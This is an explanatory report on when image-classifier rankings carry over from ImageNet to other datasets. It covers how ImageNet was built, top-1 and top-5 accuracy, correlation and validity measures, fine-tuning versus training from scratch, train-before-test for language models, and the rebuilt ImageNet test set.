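# When model rankings transfer between ImageNet and other datasets: class structure, images, labels, test-set size and the reading of regression slopes

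## Scores, rankings and what it means for a benchmark result to transfer

A benchmark in machine learning is a shared test on which researchers compare programs, called models, built for the same task. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, divide a benchmark into four parts: a learning problem, which defines what the model has to predict; a standard dataset, split into training data and evaluation data; a metric, which turns the predictions into a score; and a public leaderboard, which ranks the models by score. The ImageNet benchmark shaped image classification, the task of naming the object in a photograph. For most of the 2010s, researchers judged a new network design largely by its ImageNet score, and the successful designs were then used in medical imaging, wildlife surveys and many other fields. That practice assumes that a result on one set of photographs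 is a guide to results on others. How far this assumption holds depends on which result is meant and on what the two sets of photographs have in common.

The split in the dataset guards against memorisation. A large network can memorise its training images, so a good score on them would be little evidence that it can classify new ones. Developers may use the training set however they like, but the network is scored on the test set, a separate collection of images it has not learned from. Strict statistical practice would keep the test set locked away between uses. Moritz Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out that machine learning researchers instead put their test sets on the internet and competed on them for years. This is one reason to wonder whether a network with a high ImageNet score is better or just happens to suit the ImageNet test images.

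The word "model" can mean either an architecture or a trained network. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations containing millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The architecture is the choice of operations, their number and their order. Training then sets the weights. If someone takes an architecture developed on ImageNet and trains it from scratch on X-ray images, the architecture stays the same but the weights are entirely different. A claim that one model is better than another can therefore be about two architectures or about two trained networks, and evidence for one reading is not automatically evidence for the other.

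### The making of ImageNet

ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a lexical database of English. WordNet groups words into synsets, each representing one sense of a word and having a short definition called a gloss. *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) gives the example of "car", which belongs to two synsets, one for the motor vehicle, with synonyms such as "automobile", and one for the railway vehicle, with synonyms such as "railcar". "Is a kind of" relations link the synsets into a hierarchy, so that a husky is a working dog, a working dog is a dog, a dog is a carnivore, and so on.

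The full ImageNet database held about 14.2 million images in 21,841 synsets by August 2014. Its annual competition, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC), used only 1,000 synsets, and in most research papers "ImageNet" means the 2012 version of this smaller dataset. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers chose the classes. In the first year they drew synsets at random and removed the obscure ones by hand. No class could be an ancestor of another in the hierarchy, so the list could not include both "dog" and "husky". Later they dropped classes such as "New Zealand beach", because a beach cannot be marked off with a box, and in 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions. As a result, 120 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds, and the list has not changed since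 2012.

The organisers collected candidate pictures by sending each synset's synonyms to several image search engines. Because search engines limit the number of results per query, the organisers also added words from parent synsets ("whippet dog", "whippet greyhound") and translated the queries into other languages, including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw the pictures next to the synset's definition and marked the ones that contained the object. Several workers judged each picture, and the number who had to agree varied by class, because people disagree more about whether a picture shows a Burmese cat than about whether it shows a cat. For each synset, at least ten workers voted on an initial random sample, and the organisers used those votes to set the level of agreement required for the remaining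 pictures.

The 2012 version contains 1,281,167 training images (732 to 1,300 per class), 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers kept the test labels secret, so most ImageNet scores in papers come from the validation set, which serves as the test set in practice. When the organisers checked 1,500 of the test images by hand, they found five wrong labels, a precision of 99.7%. This means the named object is almost always in the picture, but not necessarily shown as people usually see it. Shirali and Hardt argue in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* that choosing pictures by looking at them, as the ImageNet workers did, favours stereotypical and overly simple views of each class.

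Each image carries one label, even when it shows several things, and this shaped the metric. If a photograph with the label "strawberry" also contains an apple, a program has no way of knowing which of the two to name. The competition therefore let each program make five guesses per image and counted the image as correct if any of them matched the label. In the notation of Russakovsky and colleagues, the top-5 error is

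error = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ

where N is the number of images and dᵢⱼ is 0 if guess j for image i matches the label and 1 if it does not. Top-5 accuracy is one minus this error. Top-1 accuracy, the figure more common in later research, counts only the guess in which the program has most confidence. Top-5 accuracy is forgiving in odd ways: as Freiesleben and Zezulka note, a program that answers "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" gets full marks for a miniature schnauzer. Still, the organisers found that top-1 error, top-5 error and a third measure, which penalised confusions between distant classes more heavily, all put the competition entries in the same order. The scores themselves differed from one measure to the next, as they were bound to.

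In 2012 a University of Toronto team won the ImageNet challenge with a top-5 error of 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Its network, AlexNet, led to the widespread use of deep learning in computer vision and is now the usual baseline for measuring how much later designs have improved.

### Three claims about transfer

Suppose that one network scores 80% on ImageNet and an older one scores 70%. Somebody who reports that this result "transfers" to another dataset could mean any of the following:

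- The accuracy level holds: the newer network gets about 80% of the other dataset right as well.
- The order holds: the newer network beats the older one there too.
- The size of the improvement holds: the newer network is ahead there by about as much as on ImageNet.

Discussions of benchmarks often don't separate these claims, so when accuracy levels fail to transfer, they treat the whole benchmark as having failed. Invented figures for three models and two datasets show how one claim can hold while another fails.

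| Model | Accuracy, dataset 1 | Accuracy, dataset 2 | Ratio to model A, dataset 1 | Ratio to model A, dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 70% | 42% | 1.17 | 1.05 |
| C | 80% | 56% | 1.33 | 1.40 |

Every model scores at least 20 percentage points lower on dataset 2 than on dataset 1, but the ranking transfers, with C ahead of B and B ahead of A on both. B's lead over A shrinks from ten points on dataset 1 to two on dataset 2, so switching from A to B helps much less on dataset 2 than the dataset 1 results suggest. C's lead over B grows from ten points to fourteen.

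The size of an improvement also depends on how it is measured, so a report that improvements carry over needs to specify the measure. The last two columns give what the research literature calls relative improvement, a model's accuracy divided by that of a baseline on the same dataset. If dataset 2 had halved every score, to 30%, 35% and 40%, the relative improvements would be identical on the two datasets, but the leads in percentage points would be half as large. The share of errors removed would also differ. B removes a quarter of A's errors on dataset 1 (from 40% to 30%), but would remove only a fourteenth in the halved version of dataset 2 (from 70% to 65%).

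If every accuracy stayed the same, the gaps between models would too, and if the gaps stayed the same, so would the order. The order is the easiest of the three to preserve when models are far apart, but even a small shift in scores can reverse two close models. Whether an order holds therefore depends partly on whether swaps between close models count. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) re-tests ImageNet models on newly collected pictures of the same classes. In one of its tables, the top-5 accuracies of the eleven best models fall by only 0.5 to 0.8 points, yet four neighbouring pairs swap places. That table uses an easier version of the new test set; on the main version, top-1 accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 points.

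### Measuring agreement: Pearson and rank correlation

Researchers usually condense a comparison like the one above into a correlation coefficient, and the choice of coefficient matters. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line when each model's score on one dataset is plotted against its score on the other. With scores xᵢ and yᵢ and averages x̄ and ȳ, it is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

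In the invented table, the three models lie −10, 0 and +10 points from the average on dataset 1, and −6, −4 and +10 points from it on dataset 2. This gives r = 160/√(200 × 152), or about 0.92. A value of 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising line. The coefficient does not depend on how high or how steep that line is, so the halved scores of 30%, 35% and 40% correlate perfectly with dataset 1. A high Pearson correlation is therefore no evidence that accuracy levels agree, or that a one-point gain on one dataset corresponds to a one-point gain on the other, which depends on the line's slope.

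Rank correlation depends only on the order of the models. Spearman's rho applies the Pearson formula to the models' ranks instead of their scores. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of models in the same order on both datasets, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Both are 1 for the table as it stands, despite the uneven gaps between scores. If A and B trade scores on dataset 2, so that A has 42% and B has 40%, Spearman's rho drops to 0.5 and Kendall's tau to 0.33. Pearson correlation drops only to 0.80, because model C is still far ahead of the other two and contributes most of the sum. When models range from very weak to very strong, Pearson correlation tends to be high even if models with similar scores change order between datasets.

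A perfect rank correlation can also arise by chance when few models are compared. Three models have only six possible orders, so two unrelated datasets would rank them identically one time in six.

### What validity theory adds

This report uses two labels, which are not standard terms in the literature, to distinguish two kinds of claim. Dataset-level validity is the extent to which a dataset's measurements, especially the accuracy level, hold on another dataset or for the task in general. Model-level validity is the extent to which comparisons between models, including both their order and the size of the gaps, hold on another dataset. Dataset 1 in the table has poor dataset-level validity with respect to dataset 2, but its model-level validity is good for the order and only fair for the gaps.

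The established terms come from the theory of psychological and educational testing, and most concern how far a conclusion holds beyond the original test. Liao, Taori and colleagues reviewed 107 survey papers from across machine learning and sorted the evaluation failures they found into problems of internal and external validity. Salaudeen and Hardt apply the same terms to rankings. In their usage, a ranking has internal validity if it replicates under similar conditions, such as on new pictures of the same classes, and external validity if it replicates under very different ones. They built ImageNot, a deliberately dissimilar dataset, to test external validity. In experimental psychology, "internal validity" more often means that a study supports its own causal conclusion. Most benchmark users take external validity, in Salaudeen and Hardt's sense, for granted. According to the abstract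 of *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation*, researchers and practitioners "expect (or hope)" that a model that does well on one dataset for a task will do well on others.

Construct validity is a more demanding standard, which concerns whether a test measures the abstract quality that people take it to measure. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, distinguish a criterion, which can be measured directly, from a construct, which cannot. They examine three claims that people base on ImageNet. The most modest is that an architecture can learn to predict predefined image labels. Construct validity hardly matters here, since the claim is about a criterion. A bolder claim is that ImageNet measures how well models learn general visual features. The boldest is that it measures overall visual understanding. They find the evidence for this claim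 thin, because understanding a scene also involves spatial relations, context and causes, none of which a single label captures. Even a model ranking that held on every collection of photographs would not settle this last claim.

Two kinds of external validity are easy to confuse. The first is whether a trained network performs well on new images. The second is whether an architecture learns well in a new setting, which can be tested only by training and evaluating it there. An architecture can pass the second test even if the network trained on ImageNet fails the first.

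Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score, and not of the benchmark itself. In their scheme a set of measurements M(F) on models F supports an inference I only together with further assumptions A:

M(F) ∧ A → I

They then divide the inference from an ImageNet score to a claim about image classification into stages. Generalization goes from the test images to unseen images of the same kind, and it is safe if the test data are independent of the models, drawn independently from a single distribution, and numerous enough. Extrapolation goes from there to other benchmarks. Conceptualization goes from benchmarks to the task itself, and relies more on argument than on measurement. They state each stage for "error/rank", so readers can check it separately for accuracy levels and for rankings. For ImageNet, they conclude that extrapolation largely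 fails for absolute scores, which drop sharply even under small changes to the data, but that it can be recovered for rankings. In terms of the working labels, ImageNet has weak dataset-level validity and much stronger model-level validity.

Their conclusion is more about the order of the models than the gaps between their scores. They cite work in which experts gave ImageNet images several labels where several applied. The rankings remained largely consistent, but the gains from one model to the next became smaller, as with models A and B in the invented table.

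### Who needs the order and who needs the level

A developer choosing an architecture for a new image classifier needs to know how the candidates rank on the developer's own kind of images. If architecture B beats architecture A there, B is the better choice, whether B and A score 90% and 85% or 50% and 45%. If B costs more to train or run, the size of the gain also matters, because a two-point gain may not justify the extra cost even if a ten-point gain would.

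Salaudeen and Hardt argue that the primary function of a good benchmark should be to produce robust rankings rather than accuracy figures, and Hardt's essay calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. This is persuasive for their purpose, which is progress in research methods. Salaudeen and Hardt say we should not assume it extends to benchmarks used to measure what a model can do.

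Somebody deciding whether a system is fit for use needs to know how accurate it will be on their own data. A park service cannot learn from a ranking whether its camera traps will misidentify one animal in ten or one in three, and the best of three classifiers may still be too unreliable to use. Nor can it get this accuracy from ImageNet, so it has to measure it on a sufficiently large sample of its own pictures that were not used in training.

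## Choosing the comparison: re-testing, fine-tuning or training from scratch

There are three common ways to check whether an ImageNet ranking holds on a new dataset. A researcher can test the trained networks on the new images without further training, fine-tune them on the new dataset before testing, or train their architectures on it from scratch. These methods can produce different rankings, so what a stable ranking is evidence for depends on the method.

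### What each method carries over from ImageNet

Re-testing takes the least computation. The researcher downloads the trained networks, runs them on the new test images and counts the correct answers. The weights from ImageNet training stay unchanged, including those of the last layer, which turns the network's internal description of an image into one score for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Re-testing therefore works only on datasets whose classes are ImageNet classes or correspond closely to them. If the ranking stays the same, the networks that did better on ImageNet also do better on new pictures of the same things. A stable ranking is weak evidence about architectures, since the networks have learned only from ImageNet.

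To fine-tune a network, the researcher replaces its last layer with a new one that has an output for each class in the new dataset, then trains on that dataset's training images. In full fine-tuning, the ImageNet weights are a starting point and all the weights can change. A more limited version trains only the new last layer, so the features (the numbers that reach that layer) are exactly what the network learned to compute on ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt call this version "transfer learning", a term that many authors also use for full fine-tuning. Comparing networks with fixed features shows whose features are most useful for the new task, while comparing them after full fine-tuning shows which network is the best starting point. In both cases, the result alone does not show whether a network won because of its architecture or because of how its developers trained it on ImageNet.

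Training from scratch reuses only a network's design, so it is the only one of the three methods that tests architectures directly. It is also slow. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) found that the Inception v4 network needed on average 17 times as many training steps from scratch as with fine-tuning to come close to its best accuracy. A ranking of networks trained from scratch is of limited use to people with a small dataset who are choosing a pretrained network to download.

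### Five confounds in earlier comparisons

Salaudeen and Hardt argue that the earlier evidence for stable ImageNet rankings comes mostly from comparisons in which the new dataset had too much in common with ImageNet. They list five confounds, shared properties that could explain a stable order by themselves:

- The same images: some test sets consist of ImageNet pictures with added blur, noise or other damage.
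- The same source: Recht and colleagues took their new test pictures from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had also supplied pictures for ImageNet.
- The same classes: the new pictures show the things that the networks learned to name on ImageNet.
- The same annotation procedure: paid workers again looked at candidate pictures and kept those that matched a class.
- The same weights: researchers re-tested networks trained on ImageNet and trained nothing new.

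The re-test by Recht and colleagues has all of these except the first. Whether that is a fault depends on the claim. Testing whether a trained network will correctly classify next year's photographs of the same objects requires a test set with the same classes. The shared properties become confounds when people take the result as evidence that ImageNet identified better architectures. The ranking may have held only because all the networks were trained on ImageNet, or because workers chose the new pictures in the same way as the originals.

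A researcher can remove the confounds one at a time or, as Salaudeen and Hardt did with ImageNot, all together. If the model ranking stays the same with all of them removed, none was necessary for it. If the ranking changes, the researcher cannot tell which confound mattered without changing them one at a time.

### Sixteen networks on twelve datasets

Kornblith and colleagues compared fixed features, full fine-tuning and training from scratch, using the same 16 networks and 12 datasets. The networks had top-1 accuracies on ImageNet from 71.6% to 80.8%, and included small designs for mobile phones and some of the most accurate networks of the time. The datasets had between 2,040 and 75,750 training images and covered food, birds, cars, aircraft, pets, flowers, textures, scenes and everyday objects. The researchers retrained all 16 networks on ImageNet with the same settings. For fine-tuning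 and training from scratch, they tried seven learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) with eight levels of weight decay (a pull of the weights towards zero), and chose the best combination using validation images.

| Comparison | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy (Pearson r) |
|---|---|
| Fixed features | 0.99 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.96 |
| From scratch, all 12 datasets | 0.55 |
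| From scratch, 7 datasets with under 10,000 training images | 0.29 |
| From scratch, 5 larger datasets | 0.86 |

Each correlation is between a network's ImageNet accuracy and its average accuracy over the datasets, after a transformation that stretches values near 0% and 100%. Spearman's rho was close to these correlations in the three main comparisons, at 0.99, 0.97 and 0.59.

Averaging over 12 datasets can hide reversals on individual ones. ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, which share a design but have increasing numbers of layers, scored 76.9%, 78.6% and 79.3% on ImageNet. With fixed features, their order reversed on the aircraft dataset, where they scored 58.5%, 57.4% and 56.9%. These differences may be due to chance, since they are small and the test set has only 3,333 images. ImageNet accuracy has a correlation of 0.99 with the average, so the better network on ImageNet will probably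 also be better on an unknown dataset, but this isn't guaranteed for any particular one.

Pretrained ImageNet weights mattered less on some datasets than the correlations might suggest. Inception v4 reached 93.3% on Stanford Cars after fine-tuning and 92.7% from scratch, and on the aircraft dataset it reached 89.0% and 88.8%. Kornblith and colleagues conclude that architectures transfer well even where weights do not, since the better ImageNet architectures also did better from scratch on these two datasets. Inception v4, the best of them, fits this pattern, but the rest follow it only loosely. On Stanford Cars, MobileNet v1 beat ResNet-152 from scratch by 89.6% to 88.6%, although MobileNet v1 was seven points behind on ImageNet.

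### Why the size of the training set matters

Networks trained from scratch kept their ImageNet order fairly well on the larger datasets and hardly at all on the small ones. For example, ResNet-152 scored higher than Inception v1 on ImageNet, by 79.3% to 73.6%. When both were trained from scratch, ResNet-152 also scored higher on Food-101, which has 75,750 training images (85.9% to 83.1%), but lower on Caltech-101, which has 3,060 (64.9% to 73.3%). After fine-tuning on Caltech-101, ResNet-152 again scored higher, by 93.2% to 91.7%.

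Kornblith and colleagues suggest that ImageNet accuracy depends on an architecture's capacity and its inductive bias. Capacity is how much the network can learn with enough data, and inductive bias is the set of assumptions built into the design that steer what it learns when examples are few. ImageNet has over a million training images, enough for a large network to use its capacity. With 3,000 images, inductive bias matters more relative to capacity, so a different architecture may perform best. A fine-tuned network has already learned from ImageNet, which would explain why the size of the new dataset made no significant difference to the correlation when the networks kept their ImageNet weights.

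The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The 12 datasets differ in subject, number of classes and image quality as well as in size. Kornblith and colleagues shrank some datasets step by step, but only with Inception v4, so the experiment cannot show how a ranking of architectures changes as the training set shrinks. Their results do suggest that if the ImageNet order breaks down among networks trained from scratch on 5,000 images, it may still hold with more images, and ImageNet accuracy may still be a good guide to choosing a network for fine-tuning.

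A large training set does not guarantee that rankings transfer either. In *CheXtransfer*, Ke, Ellsworth and colleagues (2021) trained 16 ImageNet architectures to detect medical conditions in a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random X-ray with the condition than to a random one without it. The rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and AUC was close to zero, at 0.08 for networks trained from scratch and 0.06 for fine-tuned ones.

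Some of this may be noise. After fine-tuning, all 16 networks had an AUC between 0.853 and 0.866, while the 95% confidence interval for each was about 0.025 wide, so the test could barely separate them. Ke and colleagues also trained every network with the same learning rate and for three passes through the data, which may have suited some architectures better than others. But when the networks were trained from scratch, their scores were further apart, from 0.814 to 0.866, and the gap between best and worst was far too large to be chance. ImageNet accuracy still did not predict the order, although the number of weights predicted it quite well (rho = 0.79). X-rays differ from ImageNet photographs in both appearance and task, and more training images evidently did not make up for that.

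### Why public checkpoints gave a different answer

Before Kornblith and colleagues obtained the correlation of 0.99 for fixed features, they tested public checkpoints, the trained networks that developers share for download. The correlation was only 0.37, which is not statistically significant with 16 networks. Two families of networks, the ResNets and the DenseNets, repeatedly beat networks with higher ImageNet accuracy.

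The cause turned out to be the way developers had trained the networks. Kornblith and colleagues traced it to four choices in the standard recipe for Inception networks, which the developers of several other networks had copied:

- Label smoothing changes the target from complete certainty about the correct class to, say, 90% certainty, with the rest spread over all classes.
- Dropout switches off a random selection of features at each training step.
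- An auxiliary head is an extra output partway through the network that also has to predict the class during training.
- The recipe also leaves out the adjustable scale in batch normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range.

These choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point. With fixed features, however, they changed average accuracy over the 12 datasets by about as much as the gap between the best and worst networks under the most favourable settings.

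Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained one architecture, ResNet-50, with nine objectives, eight times each. One objective, cosine softmax, raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 77.9%, but it cut accuracy on Stanford Cars from 60.3% to 36.7% when the features were kept fixed. After full fine-tuning, the networks trained with and without it both reached 91.3%. The objectives that improved ImageNet accuracy also made the features of pictures in the same class more alike. That makes the 1,000 classes easier to tell apart, but it discards differences within a class that may matter for another dataset. For example, ImageNet has one class for sports cars, while Stanford Cars has a separate class for each make, model and year.

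Ranking public checkpoints by their fixed features partly ranks their training recipes. Full fine-tuning removes most of this problem. After it, the best of the nine training objectives was only 0.2 points better than the standard one, averaged over eight datasets. Retraining every network with one recipe also works, but it takes a lot of computation and can put a network that depends on its own recipe at a disadvantage. When Kornblith, Shlens and Le retrained NASNet-A Large, the most accurate of the 16 networks, without its usual settings, its ImageNet accuracy dropped from 82.7% to 80.8%.

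### Train-before-test: the same preparation for every language model

Unequal preparation is a bigger problem with language models because their developers train them on different and often secret data. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) describe "training on the test task", in which developers use their knowledge of the evaluation tasks when they train a model. This isn't cheating, since the model need not see the test questions themselves. But a model may then lead a benchmark because it was trained more on that kind of question.

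In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried to remove this advantage by fine-tuning every model on a benchmark's training questions before testing it on that benchmark. They used 61 models from six families and 24 benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice tests of language, common sense, science, mathematics and medicine. For each model and benchmark, they trained for five passes, tried three learning rates, and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions, which gave them 1,464 fine-tuned models.

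The average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks was 0.52 when the models were tested as released and 0.76 when they were fine-tuned first. Fine-tuning raised agreement for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.52 means that two benchmarks rank about 76% of model pairs in the same order, and 0.76 means about 88%. Putting five worked examples in front of each question, a much lighter form of preparation, raised the average to only 0.61.

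The agreement between rankings seems to reflect something that was there before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues took models that had been through general training only and measured how well each one predicted ordinary text. The resulting order agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (tau = 0.78). This is some evidence against the idea that fine-tuning creates the agreement by making all the models alike.

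Much of the agreement is probably due to model size. The 61 models range from 70 million to 14 billion weights, and large models usually beat small ones on every benchmark. Among models with 7 to 8 billion weights, average agreement was only 0.19 without fine-tuning and 0.28 with it. Fine-tuning before testing increased agreement in every size group, but it came nowhere near producing a single ranking of similarly sized models, which people choosing a model often need.

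An obvious objection to train-before-test is that most people who use a language model never fine-tune it. If one model answers mathematics questions better because it has had more practice, a user who wants answers today should still choose it. Zhang and colleagues accept that models should be tested as released to judge whether they are ready for use, and propose train-before-test for choosing a model to adapt. They add that picking a benchmark close to one's own purpose is less reliable than it sounds, since model rankings on even the two mathematics benchmarks agreed only moderately without fine-tuning (0.55, against 0.84 with it). But for someone using a released model, that is a reason to test it on their own questions rather than to fine-tune first.

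The method also needs training questions, which many newer benchmarks lack, and it only works on models whose developers allow fine-tuning. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a variant that replaces the training questions with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of example answers. The variant made the model rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, much more similar.

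### What to decide before the first training run

The first step is to choose the models. A wide range of model quality tends to raise the correlation, as it did for the language models. Researchers who want to know whether ImageNet can separate two good candidates therefore need several models of about the same quality as those candidates, and they should report the agreement among these models as well as the overall figure.

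Researchers should also write down their grounds for excluding datasets before they see the rankings, because dropping datasets afterwards can make almost any set of benchmarks agree. Zhang and colleagues dropped one benchmark because its ranking of the released models ran opposite to nearly all the others, which they attributed to an odd question format. The exclusion probably worked against their own finding, since it raised the agreement without fine-tuning.

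Unequal tuning can also distort a comparison. Tuning is the search for good hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that people choose before training starts. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on language models by comparing optimisers, the rules that adjust a network's weights during training. Developers of new optimisers had often reported training up to twice as fast as with AdamW, the standard one. Wen and colleagues found that tuning only the learning rate of a widely used AdamW baseline could double its speed. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast, and on the largest models the advantage shrank to 1.1 times.

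Every model should get the same tuning effort, meaning the same number of trial runs over the same range of settings, rather than identical settings. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion, one of the new optimisers, and about 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value would have handicapped one of them. The same may be true of architectures, which is why the fixed settings in the X-ray comparison are a weakness. Wen and colleagues also saw optimisers change rank late in training, when the learning rate falls, so the length of training has to be fixed as well, and only the final results should be compared.

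Even with equal tuning budgets, the experimenter still has to choose which settings to search. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, repeated a well-known experiment in which Adam, a popular optimiser, did worse than simpler ones at training an image classifier. The original researchers had tuned the learning rate and left Adam's other settings at their defaults. When Cooper and colleagues also tuned one of those, a small constant called epsilon, Adam did just as well as the others. Significance tests don't correct for the choice of settings to search, because they account only for random variation in the results.

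Two training runs of the same architecture end with different accuracies if they use different seeds. The seed is a number that determines the random starting weights and the order of the training images. Kornblith, Shlens and Le point out that their significance tests compare trained networks rather than architectures, since they did not measure this variation. A claim about architectures requires training each one with the same set number of seeds, more than just one or two, and a rule for ties. For instance, two architectures could count as equal if the gap between their average accuracies is within what different seeds could produce. Reporting only the best seed for each architecture would favour those whose accuracy varies most between seeds.

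Salaudeen and Hardt warn that an experimenter who knows the ImageNet ranking may keep adjusting a network that comes out too low and stop once it reaches its usual place. Each adjustment can look reasonable, but the ranking then transfers because of the tuning. To prevent this in ImageNot, they fixed the number of runs per model and would widen the search only if some model failed to train at all, and then for every model. Under this rule, a network that trains properly but finishes below its ImageNet rank gets no extra runs for that reason. It also helps to choose settings on validation images and leave the test set until the end.

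## Keeping the classes and collecting new images

The mildest change to a benchmark keeps its classes and replaces its images, so trained networks can be tested again without retraining. In the best-known experiment of this kind, ImageNet accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points, but the models' ranking hardly changed. Later researchers traced much of the drop to the step in which people decide which of the collected images to keep.

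### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* tested whether networks had overfit the 50,000 validation images after years of re-use. The cleanest test would use images that ImageNet's makers had collected with the originals but kept hidden. Recht and colleagues knew of no such images, so they repeated the collection process.

They replicated the validation set rather than the training set because nearly all the validation pictures came from one source, Flickr. For each class, they searched Flickr for the WordNet synonyms and at first downloaded up to 100 pictures. The search initially covered one year, starting on July 11, 2012, the day after the final release of the 2012 dataset, because ImageNet might already have used the good pictures from earlier years. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" order might depend on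 networks trained on ImageNet and so favour pictures those networks recognise. Where a class had too few usable pictures, they widened the search, for example to a second year. They ended up with 208,145 candidates.

As with the original ImageNet, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk selected the candidate images that showed the class. They viewed the images in grids of 48, with instructions to include partly hidden objects but exclude drawings and paintings. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is the image's selection frequency. Each grid also contained a few original validation images, so the same workers judged old and new images. The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71.

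The published accounts of ImageNet do not give the level of agreement that its makers required for each class, so Recht and colleagues could not apply the original rule. They tried three rules of their own, each of which takes ten images per class and gives a test set of 10,000:

- MatchedFrequency imitates the original images. For each class, the researchers sorted the original images into five bins by selection frequency and drew new images in the same proportions.
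- Threshold0.7 takes ten images that at least 70% of the workers ticked.
- TopImages takes the ten images with the highest selection frequency.

The researchers then reviewed every image themselves and replaced the unsuitable ones. In one draft, about half of the "great white sharks" were museum models or statues, which are less common in ImageNet. On MatchedFrequency, this review raised the accuracy of their checking network by about four points, so it cannot have caused the drop.

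### What happened to the level and the order

Recht and colleagues re-tested 67 models, from methods older than AlexNet to the best networks of 2018. The table shows average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, and its last three columns are derived from the models' published top-1 ranks.

| Selection rule | Average selection frequency | Change in top-1 accuracy | Models that kept their place | Largest move | Spearman's rho with the original order |
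|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 | 32 of 67 | 5 places | 0.997 |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 | 21 of 67 | 5 places | 0.995 |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 | 17 of 67 | 7 places | 0.993 |

All three test sets come from the same pool, and the researchers had checked the labels of all three, yet changing the selection rule alone moves average accuracy by 14 points. This is about the gap between the best and worst networks they tested, excluding AlexNet and a small network designed to match it. The ranking of the networks stayed closest to the original on the test set where accuracy fell most, so a large drop in accuracy does not mean that the ranking has changed much.

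The rank correlations are high largely because the models vary so widely in original accuracy, from 21% to 83%. The order is less stable among models with similar accuracies. The eight models in places 43 to 50 scored between 73.3% and 74.2% on the original images. On MatchedFrequency they fill the same eight places, but their new order is only weakly related to the old one (Kendall's tau is 0.21). One of them, BN-Inception, moves from sixth of the eight to first. At the top of the original ranking, two versions of PNASNet were ahead of two versions of NASNet. Both NASNets rank higher on the new images, although all four models score within about 0.1 points of each other. With 10,000 test images, swaps between models this close may be due to chance.

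### Overfitting, different images or chance

A drop in accuracy can have several causes, and Recht and colleagues split it into three parts. Let S be the original test images and D the population of images they came from, and let S′ and D′ be the same for the new test set. If L is a model's error rate, then

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The first bracket, the adaptivity gap, measures overfitting to the test set. People chose and tuned models by their score on S, so the error on S may be lower than the error on fresh images from the same population. The second bracket, the distribution gap, is the effect of drawing the new images from a slightly different population. The third, sampling error, is due to chance in which images were drawn for the new test set. With 10,000 images, it is very unlikely to exceed about one point, so it cannot explain a drop of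 12 points.

The adaptivity gap and the distribution gap can't be separated for a single model, because we can measure only their sum. Comparing models of different ages helps, because a network from 2018 came after many more rounds of tuning on the validation images than AlexNet did. If overfitting were the main cause, part of the later network's lead would not carry over to new images, so its accuracy would drop more than AlexNet's.

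The later networks lost slightly less accuracy. The best of them went from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss of 10.7 points, while AlexNet went from 56.5% to 44.0%, a loss of 12.5. Recht and colleagues found a stronger version of the same pattern when they rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes. Experiments on CIFAR-10 take little compute, and researchers had probably tuned their models on it even more. The best network lost 2.9 points, while a much older method lost 12.5.

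This comparison cannot exclude overfitting that inflates every model's score by about the same amount. If years of re-use had inflated every ImageNet score by four points, all models would lose those four points on new images, and the later models would keep their full lead. To detect this, researchers would need new images from exactly the original population. Recht and colleagues therefore suggest that makers of future benchmarks hide an extra test set for several years.

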